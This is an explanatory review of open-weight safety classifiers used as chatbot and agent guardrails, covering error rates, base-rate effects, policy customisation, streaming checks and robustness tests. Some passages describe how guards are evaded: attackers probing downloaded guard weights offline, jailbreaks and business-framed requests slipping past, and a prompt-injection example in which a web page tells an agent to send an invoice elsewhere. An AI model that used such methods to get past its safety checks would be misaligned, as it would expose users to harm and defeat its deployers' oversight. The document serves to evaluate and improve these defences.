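# Open-weight safety classifiers as guardrails: readiness for production and the limits of static defences

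## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that reads the inputs or outputs of another AI system and judges whether they break a policy, meaning a written statement of what to flag and what to allow. Companies put guards around chatbots because language models sometimes produce harmful material and because some users try hard to get it. A guardrail consists of the guard, the cut-off score at which a request is flagged, and the action taken after that. Somebody has to choose both the cut-off and the action.

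Many guards are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters as a file that anyone can download, run and retrain. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that the tools websites already used to moderate comments were a poor fit for AI systems, because they did not distinguish a user's question from an AI system's answer and each enforced one fixed policy. They added that the underlying models were small and that outsiders could not retrain them, since they had access only through the provider's interface.

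### Where a guard sits and what comes back

A guard can check the user's message before the main model receives it, check the model's answer before the user receives it, or do both. Checking the message avoids generating an answer that nobody will see, but the guard can assess only the request. Checking the answer covers what the model produced. The survey *SoK* (2025) adds a third option, which is to check while the main model is still computing. For models that can also run code or call other software, *guardscope* (2026) describes toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails, which can check the execution of an action as well as the text before and after it.

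Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input to Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor. The deployer assembles a text containing an instruction, a list of harm categories (the taxonomy) and the conversation. To check a user's message, the deployer must leave out the model's answer. To check an answer, the deployer includes both, since a reply such as "yes, that would work" can't be judged without the question. The guard returns the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by codes for the relevant categories. Inan and colleagues also read a score from the probability that the guard assigns to the first token, or word fragment, of its verdict.

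OpenAI's hosted moderation service returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. If an application streams its answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole answer is complete, when the user may already have read it.

The simplest response to a flag is to block the flagged content. The deployer can also log the flag, route the request to a stricter check, send it to a person, or act against an account that keeps producing flags. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block, and notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. UC San Diego, which offers a guard to developers on its campus AI service, asks them to log the decision without logging the sensitive input, and to define what the application does when the guard's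 output is missing or invalid. The second request matters when the guard is overloaded and times out, because letting requests through removes the protection and stopping them takes the product down.

### Rules, trained classifiers and prompted models

The oldest kind of guard is a hand-written rule, such as a list of banned phrases. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A third option is to give a general language model the policy in plain words and have it judge whether a text complies. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that these judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers.

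These types of classifier overlap. Llama Guard is a general language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, that Meta turned into a classifier. An in-house team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Meta trained the model on three quarters of them. Llama Guard still reads its categories from the text it receives, as a prompted model would. The slower method is also not always more accurate. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers an open-weight guard that reasons through a policy before answering, says that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its own task, with less delay and at lower cost.

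Rules, unlike the other methods, can enforce some policies without error. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model able to produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a given string is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, because an algorithm can search the text for them. A policy against programs that would do a certain thing when run does not, for the same reason that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Under such a policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

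The infinitely many strings that a guardrail gets wrong may include none that anyone will ever type, and Amer and colleagues state that their result puts no floor under the average error. The result does rule out a general promise of a perfect guardrail. A phrase list is exact only about phrases, while the deployer cares about harm. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone writing a requirement of this kind specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. To apply such a rate, the deployer has to count errors.

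### Counting errors

Suppose 100,000 requests reach a guard in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. The guard catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. Each request falls into one of four cells: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, or harmless and allowed.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN), or misses |
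| Harmless (99,000) | 3,960 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 95,040 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list them as follows, with the figures from the table filled in:

- Recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
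- False-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 3,960 / 99,000 = 4%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 4,860 = 18.5%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.31.

The list deliberately leaves out accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. This guard's accuracy is 95.9%, but a guard that never flagged anything would score 99%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy because, when most records are harmless, it can stay high while much of the risk goes undetected.

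A miss exposes somebody to harmful material or helps somebody cause harm, while a false alarm affects a user who did nothing wrong and the staff who handle the complaint. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to a local language setting, reports the false-positive rate because false alarms had hurt the user experience and raised maintenance costs in its developers' field deployments.

Most guards can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The guard produces a score, and the guardrail blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. At the lowest threshold, the guard flags everything, which gives it perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%. Choosing a threshold therefore fixes a pair of error rates, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone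 Updates* (2026) calls the operating point. A published recall figure is nearly useless without the false-positive rate, because any guard can reach any recall if its threshold is low enough.

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The 18.5% in the list above surprises people. The guard catches nine harmful requests in ten and leaves 96% of harmless ones alone, and still more than four in five of its flags are mistakes. The cause is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, and Bayes' theorem gives

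precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

With b at 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.009 and the false alarms add 0.0396 to the bottom. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the top shrinks to 0.0009 while the false alarms hardly move. The same guard, at the same threshold, then looks like this for every 100,000 requests:

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
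|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,000 | 95.7% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 900 | 3,960 | 18.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 3,996 | 2.2% | 0.04 |

The top row resembles a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, describes F1 as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments. F1 works for ranking guards on the same test set, but the last column shows that it does not carry over to live traffic with a different mix of harmful and harmless items. A deployer who reads "F1 of 0.93" as a forecast would be misled.

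Raising recall barely improves precision. At the 1% base rate, a guard that caught all 1,000 harmful requests with the same 4% false-positive rate would raise precision only from 18.5% to 20.2%. Keeping recall at 90% and halving the false-positive rate to 2% would raise it to 31%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools that predict violent re-arrest, gives the general bound. At a 1% base rate, half the flags can be right only if recall is at least 99 times the false-positive rate. For the guard above, recall is 22.5 times the false-positive rate. With 90% recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%, or about 0.09% at a base rate of 0.1%.

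The same problem arose in computer security long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network producing a million log records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms altogether. The traffic figures were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

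How much low precision matters depends on what a flag triggers. In the example, 18.5% precision is fine if flagged requests go to a slower and better check, which then has to handle only 4,860 items instead of 100,000, but it is indefensible if a flag closes the user's account. Only about one in a thousand unflagged requests is harmful, mostly because 99% of all requests were harmless to begin with.

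Deployers seldom know the base rate before launch, so a precision figure should be reported with the base rate it assumes. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose this for systems meant to stop deepfake fraud in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. Measuring precision on live traffic is better still. The formula also treats recall as a constant, but recall changes once people start trying to get past the guard. How well recall holds up under these attempts is the guard's adversarial robustness, which needs a separate test.

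### What can stay fixed

Critics often call guardrails static, which can mean that the policy, the guard's weights or the threshold is fixed. A deployer can change any one of these without changing the others.

Llama Guard's users can rewrite the category descriptions in its input without changing the weights. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard around this ability, and its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that updating a policy in the company's internal version takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its hosted moderation service, and warns that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A guardrail set to block scores above 0.8 may therefore behave differently after an upgrade, even if the deployer has changed nothing. Moving the threshold is the easiest change, but it only trades missed harmful content against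 wrongly flagged safe content, and it can't make a guard recognise a kind of fraud that neither its policy nor its training covered.

Fixed controls have merits that their critics tend to overlook. If the policy, weights and threshold do not change, the same input always or nearly always gets the same verdict, so an auditor can replay a disputed decision from months earlier. A test result stays valid for the items tested until the deployer changes something, and the deployer can compare a revised guard with the old one on identical data. With a hand-written rule, the deployer can also show a blocked user the exact line responsible, and matching a phrase takes almost no time. A guardrail that changed every day would lose many of these advantages. But a fixed guardrail is predictable, so anyone who finds a wording that gets through can keep using it until somebody notices.

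### What open weights change

With an open-weight guard, the deployer decides when the model changes, whereas the provider decides for a hosted guard. The deployer can run an open-weight guard on its own machines, which keeps users' messages in-house and can reduce delay. It can also pin one version for as long as it likes, or retrain the guard on its own traffic. Inan and colleagues' reasons for releasing Llama Guard's weights included freeing users from paid, bandwidth-limited interfaces and letting others adapt the model. However, a pinned guard doesn't improve unless the deployer updates it.

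Attackers can download an open-weight classifier just as deployers can. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers partly by what they know about the model they face, and here they can know almost everything. They can make as many attempts as their hardware allows and read the exact score each time, without the deployer seeing any of it. With a hosted guard, they would have to send requests that the provider can log, limit and trace to an account. An attack developed on the downloaded weights is likely to work against every deployer who runs the model unmodified. Retraining the guard, or keeping the policy text and threshold private, reduces the attacker's advantage somewhat, though it is hard to say how much, because a weakness in the public version may survive in versions derived from it. Independent researchers have the same access and sometimes find weaknesses before attackers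 do.

None of this helps when the main model is also open-weight and a user runs it at home, because the guard is a separate program that the user can leave out.

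## Keyword rules and guards with fixed categories

A keyword filter compares each message with a list of words, phrases or patterns and flags the message if anything matches. Most filters first convert the text to lower case and remove odd spacing, so that trivial variants still match. A single regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings, can match anything in the format of a payment card number, so other methods are unlikely to do much better on targets with a fixed format.

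Keyword rules miss harmful requests that use words nobody thought to list. Some people avoid the listed words on purpose, while others use slang, misspell a word or write in another language. The listed words also appear in harmless messages from nurses, crime novelists and lawyers. A longer list catches more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones.

### Harmless text that shares the vocabulary

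The test suite *XSTest* (2023) measures how often chat models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts include questions such as how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, which one tested version of Llama 2 dismissed as meaningless. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. In this respect, the tested models had learned to behave somewhat like keyword filters.

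Guards can have the same fault. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, studied it on Chinese legal questions, where a harmless user may well ask whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article. Chen models the fault with a simple formula:

probability of a violation ≈ σ(sum of α over alarming words − sum of β over words that mark a genuine enquiry)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are the weights that a guard in effect gives to each word. If the α terms are much larger than the β terms, the alarming words determine the verdict regardless of the rest of the sentence. Chen offers the formula as a heuristic and does not claim that the network computes it.

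Chen tested this idea by altering prompts in two ways. The first kept the alarming words but changed the surrounding phrases that mark an enquiry. A model with 322 million parameters, not yet tuned for legal questions, still gave a violation probability above 0.88. After tuning, it gave harmless enquiries 0.003 and attacks 0.992. The second inserted criminal law terms into neutral questions, which raised the untuned model's false alarms by 84.2% but barely affected the tuned model. The paper does not report the number of altered prompts, so the test is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

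The main test set provides firmer evidence. The untuned model flagged 85 of 238 harmless legal questions (35.7%), while the tuned model flagged one. The tuned model also missed fewer violations, 6 of 369 compared with 57. Training on examples that pair alarming words with innocent purposes can evidently reduce both kinds of error, at least on questions like those in the training data.

Chen also tested a classifier that needs less computing power and works from how often each word occurs in a message and how rare it is elsewhere. Its accuracy was 95.4% on the legal questions but 53.3% on 2,100 general Chinese safety questions. Chen's counts imply that it flagged about 36% of the unsafe general questions and 38% of the safe ones, which is slightly worse than flagging at random. Legal tuning also cut the neural guard's accuracy on the general questions from 60.3% to 56.8%. Mixing 458 more general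 examples into the training raised it to 65.1%, but a guard that never flagged anything would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the questions were safe.

### "No free lunch" in 2025

In April 2025, Kumar and colleagues proposed that this tension is general. Under their "no free lunch" hypothesis, any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through must either make answers less useful or add false alarms and delay. They compared hosted moderation services, small trained classifiers and general language models acting as judges. They tested each judge with three versions of its instructions: a short list of ten forbidden categories, a detailed version with definitions, and one requiring step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

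Five of the test sets contained attacks and five contained ordinary or merely suspicious-looking requests. The score was a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each class according to the number of items in it. A selection of the results shows how far apart the guards were:

| Guard | PHTest (harmless but suspicious-looking) | SAGE (attacks) | WildJailbreak (attacks) | Mean delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
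| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Guardrails AI | 0.917 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.35 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.897 | 0.636 | 0.96 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.778 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step | 0.821 | 0.983 | 0.895 | 1.86 s |

Azure's perfect score on PHTest means little by itself, since a guard that never flagged anything would get the same score. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had the opposite problem of flagging too much. It scored 0.994 on a set of advanced attacks but only 0.112 on a popular collection of harmless ready-made prompts. Buyers need results on both attacks and harmless prompts to choose between guards.

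The two Gemini rows are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because only the instructions differ. Asking for reasoning raised the scores on attacks, lowered the score on harmless prompts and made the guard more than four times slower. Comparisons between products support the hypothesis less. Enkrypt AI's guard beat Guardrails AI's on all ten test sets and was also faster, so switching to it would have involved no trade-off on anything the study measured. Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, which is a reason for caution about that comparison. Still, a guard faces a trade-off only when it is already about as good as its design allows, and many were not. The general models in the study are now several generations old, so the scores are best read as historical results.

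### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard, already more than a year old by then, was an attempt to replace keyword matching with judgment about categories. Like Llama Guard 4, it takes an instruction, a list of categories and the conversation as input. The input also describes in plain language what each category allows and forbids, and specifies the form of the answer. The guard then generates its verdict one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a reply.

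The original model had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues built the training data from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team, the staff who test models by attacking them, labelled both the prompts and the replies. The labelled prompts were spread very unevenly across the categories, with 3,915 for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm.

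A model trained on one unchanging list of categories could learn to ignore the list and apply the categories it had memorised. Inan and colleagues wanted their guard to judge a text only against the categories it was given, so they varied the list during training. In some examples they deleted a random selection of the categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not learn that code 3 always meant criminal planning.

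Besides rewriting descriptions and moving the threshold, a deployer can therefore delete categories or add a few worked examples without retraining. Deleting a category should stop the guard from enforcing it, and leaving only one turns the guard into a detector for that harm. Inan and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 with two to four examples added per category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856.

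Those gains are real but small, and the starting score was already high, which suggests that the two policies mostly agreed. The result is therefore little evidence of how the guard would handle a policy that contradicts its training. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, for example, even an entirely supportive reply to a suicidal user is a violation unless it links to health resources. A counselling service could write a different rule into the input, but it would have to test whether the guard follows it.

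Other properties are fixed in the weights, and no wording in the input can reliably change them. Nearly all of the training text was in English. The guard may not recognise a drug or fraud that emerged after its training data was collected. It is also a language model, and Inan and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in the text it checks could alter its verdict. The usual remedy for a badly fitting policy is retraining, and Llama Guard reduced the amount of data this required. With a fifth of the training data from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, it matched a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Later guards focused instead on letting deployers supply the policy at run time.

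Later Llama Guard models kept this design. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes a guard built on Llama 3.1 that covers eight languages and uses a hazard list from the industry body MLCommons instead of Meta's six categories. Meta also tuned it for systems that search the web or run code. Llama Guard 4 is 50% larger but scored lower on the text benchmarks in Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). On English prompts, Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 79.4 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. On responses in a range of languages, the averages were 65.8 and 53.4. The report comes from the makers of a competing guard, and every benchmark has its own policy, so the figures partly measure how well Meta's categories match other people's labels. They still show that deployers shouldn't assume the newest version is the best for their use.

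### A third label for disputed cases

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, addresses the problem of fit. Zhao and colleagues noticed that public benchmarks label borderline prompts inconsistently. Some label a risky-sounding question as safe, on the assumption that the main model will answer it responsibly. Others label it as unsafe so that it is blocked before it reaches the model. A guard with only two labels will therefore mislabel these prompts on one set of benchmarks or the other. The benchmarks differ less on responses, where the text to be judged already exists.

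The guard uses a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The deployer chooses whether to treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The guard also assigns a category from a fixed list, which includes politically sensitive topics and copyright, and labels whether a response is a refusal.

Few human labellers had marked anything as controversial, so Zhao and colleagues used models to create the label. They split 1.19 million training examples into two halves. On one half they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model strict and the other lenient. (The technical report is inconsistent about which mix produces which.) They then ran both models on the other half and labelled an item "controversial" if the two classifications differed. The team repeated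 the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to clean up the labels. "Controversial" thus means that an item lies near the boundary between a strict and a lenient classifier. Such items probably overlap with those people dispute, but the team did not ask people which items they dispute.

To avoid the balloon problem, the team also gave the training set pairs of prompts with the same sentence structure, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The pairs were meant to keep the guard from treating "make" as a sign of danger.

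The choice of mode matters a great deal. These are F1 scores for the version with 8 billion parameters, on prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven English sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report an average of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best earlier guard, but they use the better mode for each benchmark. If the mode stays fixed, their scores give the averages in the last row, both slightly below PolyGuard's. On responses, the lead doesn't depend on this choice, since strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best earlier guard.

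Picking the mode after seeing the answers overstates the guard's performance as a general-purpose product. The result is more realistic for a deployer who can test both modes on a labelled sample of its own traffic. However, the third label gives that deployer only two modes, and the chosen mode applies to every category. A medical service that wants to be lenient about drugs and strict about hate speech would have to combine the label with the category in its own code.

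### Judging a response while it appears

When a chatbot streams its answer, a deployer whose guard needs the complete response must either hold the answer back or risk having to withdraw it. Running the guard repeatedly on the unfinished text is possible but wasteful. Unless the software saves its earlier work, a guard that rereads everything after each new block of 32 tokens must read 16,896 tokens to check a response of 1,024 tokens, more than 16 times the response's length.

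The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once. Zhao and colleagues attached two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One judges the user's prompt when it is complete, and the other judges the response after every token. The response classifier uses the model's internal summary of everything so far to assign a severity and a category. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the guard flags a response only after two tokens in a row are rated unsafe or controversial.

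Training it required knowing at which token a response turns harmful. Human labellers seldom agree on that, so the team located the token automatically. They cut each harmful response off after every token and had several language models continue it from there. If the ordinary Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. This test alone would flag some harmless openings, since certain models drift into harmful text whatever comes before. A larger model, instructed not to guess what came next, therefore checked whether the fragment itself was already unsafe. The team marked the first token that passed both checks as the boundary and labelled everything after it harmful.

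Judging partial text lowered F1 by about two points on average. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the average on English responses fell from 83.9 to 81.1. The smallest model's score on multilingual prompts fell further, from 74.8 to 64.4. A deployer choosing the smallest model for speed would want to test it in its own languages first.

The delay figures measure amounts of text, not time. Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and in nearly 86% of them the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. In another 569 samples, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the guard caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens (very roughly a hundred words) in about 66.8% of cases. In the remaining third, the guard either reacted only after a user watching the reasoning would have seen more than 128 tokens, or never reacted.

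Even a fast guard can flag unsafe text only after the model has generated it, so a deployer who wants nobody to see that text has to keep a short buffer. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that holds back 40 tokens, deletes the unsafe passage when the guard flags it, and has the main model try again up to five times. On prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, the share of safe responses from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an extra 70 tokens on average. With written reasoning switched on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and the wait was 101 tokens.

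*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a streaming guard to forecast whether the rest of a response will be harmful, so that it can act before harmful text appears. For training, Qwen3Guard in strict mode scores sample continuations of each response, so the new guard inherits Qwen3Guard's definition of harm.

Streaming also makes the software harder to deploy. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard stream* notes that the two classifiers come as code which the deployer must download and agree to run, and that this code fails with version 5 of the standard Transformers library. The ordinary Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as text, which may be malformed. *qwen3 guard* says that Mozilla.ai's wrapper treats an unreadable verdict as a failed check, so it errs towards blocking.

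### Chat categories meet agents

These categories all describe harmful content, but an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as email or a bank account) can do damage by following text that contains nothing offensive. "Send the March invoice to this address" is a routine request if the user wrote it, but an attempt at theft if it came from a web page the agent read. Planting instructions in material that an agent will process is called prompt injection.

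Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 8B on both kinds of problem in July 2026. On 60 hand-written tool calls, which included leaks of personal data and destructive commands, the guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On items from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' tasks. Its miss rate was about three times as high on AgentDojo as on the hand-written calls (46% against 15%), with nearly the same rate of false alarms.

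The AgentDojo figure rests on 35 attackers' goals, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 38% to 70%. The guard also received only the bare instructions, without the tool call or the events that led up to it. Some of the goals look harmless in that form, and labels from a panel of models from seven companies matched one another more closely than they matched the benchmark's. The text alone may therefore not be enough to classify some of the 46% that the guard missed, and a better list of categories would not help it catch those.

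In another experiment, Ray isolated the effect of an instruction's source by building 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and wording. In one member of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output. A guard that reads only the action must score 50% at telling them apart. Ray also tested general Qwen models that were told where each instruction came from. The smallest scored 50%, one with 3 billion parameters scored 56% and one with 7 billion scored 97%. An agent guard therefore needs to receive the source of an instruction and be able to use it. Llama Guard's input distinguishes the user from the AI system, but its categories include no rule about who may authorise a payment.

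Blocking also works differently with agents, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray put the 3-billion-parameter model in front of a working agent's tools for 949 runs. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the guard blocked 78% of the agent's proposed calls, and the share of tasks completed dropped from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, five attacks succeeded only when the guard was present because a blocked step had led the agent to act differently, an effect that a test on recorded calls cannot detect.

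Hand-written rules are still the better tool for some agent policies. Ray proves that a simple program can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, using a running total and a comparison, provided that the recorded amounts and dates are reliable. The same holds for a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. An attacker can't get around these rules by rewording a request, because the rules don't depend on wording. Deciding whether an email contains personal data, however, still requires a guard that can make mistakes.

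## Open guards tested on unfamiliar prompts

Most of a guard's published scores come from public benchmarks, and its developer may have trained it on the same prompts or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated guard can do well on a test without having learned to recognise the harm the test covers, so its score is a poor predictor of how it will handle unpublished prompts.

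*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested for this problem by running ten open-weight guards on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written by Young. Most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules, and many had circulated online since 2022 or 2023. The new prompts were mainly requests in plausible professional settings. Each guard classified each prompt once.

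The guards came from Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard), IBM (Granite Guardian), Google (ShieldGemma), NVIDIA (Nemotron) and Meta, plus a community copy of the original Llama Guard. Young ranked them by accuracy:

| Guard | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
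| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.7% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 7B (community copy) | 38.0% | not given | not given |

Qwen3Guard ranked first overall but had the largest gap between its results on public and new prompts, at 57.2 points. Young concluded that buyers should judge guards mainly by this gap, and that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (6.5 points) or Llama Guard 3 1B (9.9 points) may be better where new attacks are likely.

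### Separating recall from the mix of prompts

The public and new columns are not comparable because accuracy includes the harmless prompts that a guard correctly allows, and the public set had a much larger share of them. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a gap of 31.6 points.

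Recall avoids this problem because it covers only harmful prompts. Young doesn't report recall separately for public and new prompts, but the published figures are enough to calculate it if we assume that each guard judged all ten harmless new prompts correctly. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts (33.8%). Subtracting the ten harmless ones leaves 39 of 135 harmful prompts, or 29%. It flagged 767 of all 935 harmful prompts (82.0%), so it would have flagged 728 of the 800 public ones, or 91%. These calculations use totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, which reproduce the overall accuracies, although the rows of one table add up to 1,545 prompts.

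The same steps give the recall figures below, which are calculated here and do not appear in Young's paper. The last column comes directly from Young's results.

| Guard | Recall, public (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 29% | 9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85% | 37% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 83% | 43% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59% | 47% | 36% |
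| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 51% | 46% | 34% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49% | 22% | 6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 49% | 19% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 34% | 24% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22% | 19% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new prompts, and its recall fell slightly more than its accuracy. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall was poor on both sets of prompts and barely changed between them, so its reported gap of 26 points is nearly all due to the mix of prompts. The assumption about the ten harmless prompts makes little difference to these results. If a guard had misjudged all ten, its recall on the new prompts would be about 7 points higher, which would put Qwen3Guard at 36%.

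There were only 135 harmful new prompts, so sampling error alone gives Qwen3Guard's 29% a range of roughly 22% to 37%. The true range is probably wider, because prompts written to a common plan resemble one another. A fall of about 60 points is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the four or five best guards on the new prompts could easily be.

The recalculated figures also weaken Young's buying advice. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has a small gap, but it flagged only 46% of the harmful new prompts and misjudged 34% of the harmless ones. The larger Granite Guardian 3.3 8B flagged about as many harmful new prompts (43%) and made about a third as many errors on harmless ones. A guard that flagged prompts at random would have no gap in recall, so a small gap is an advantage only if the guard also has decent recall and few false alarms.

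Young also found that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family, and suggested that the smaller ones may memorise less. Llama Guard 3 1B scored higher than the 8B version, but it also flagged 36% of harmless prompts, against 3% for the 8B. The test rewarded guards that flag a lot, because 64.7% of its prompts were harmful. Flagging every prompt would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guards. At least for Llama Guard, the difference in scores probably reflects each version's default threshold more than any benefit of being small.

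### Why recall falls on new prompts

Young suspects that the guards' training data contained the public prompts (contamination), but says that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may also have differed in style from anything the guards had trained on (distribution shift), or just been harder. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles expected to succeed.

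Young's results by category suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Across all ten guards, 46% of the jailbreaks from the largest public collection got through, even though they had been online for years. For the plain requests in JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, between 8% and 24% got through, depending on the category. For new prompts set in a business context, 87% did. Being public evidently doesn't make a prompt easy to catch, and how openly it states its harmful intent seems to matter a great deal.

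Some of the recorded misses may also be due to differences in policy. Young's annotators agreed closely on which new prompts a model should refuse, but a guard's own policy may permit some of those prompts.

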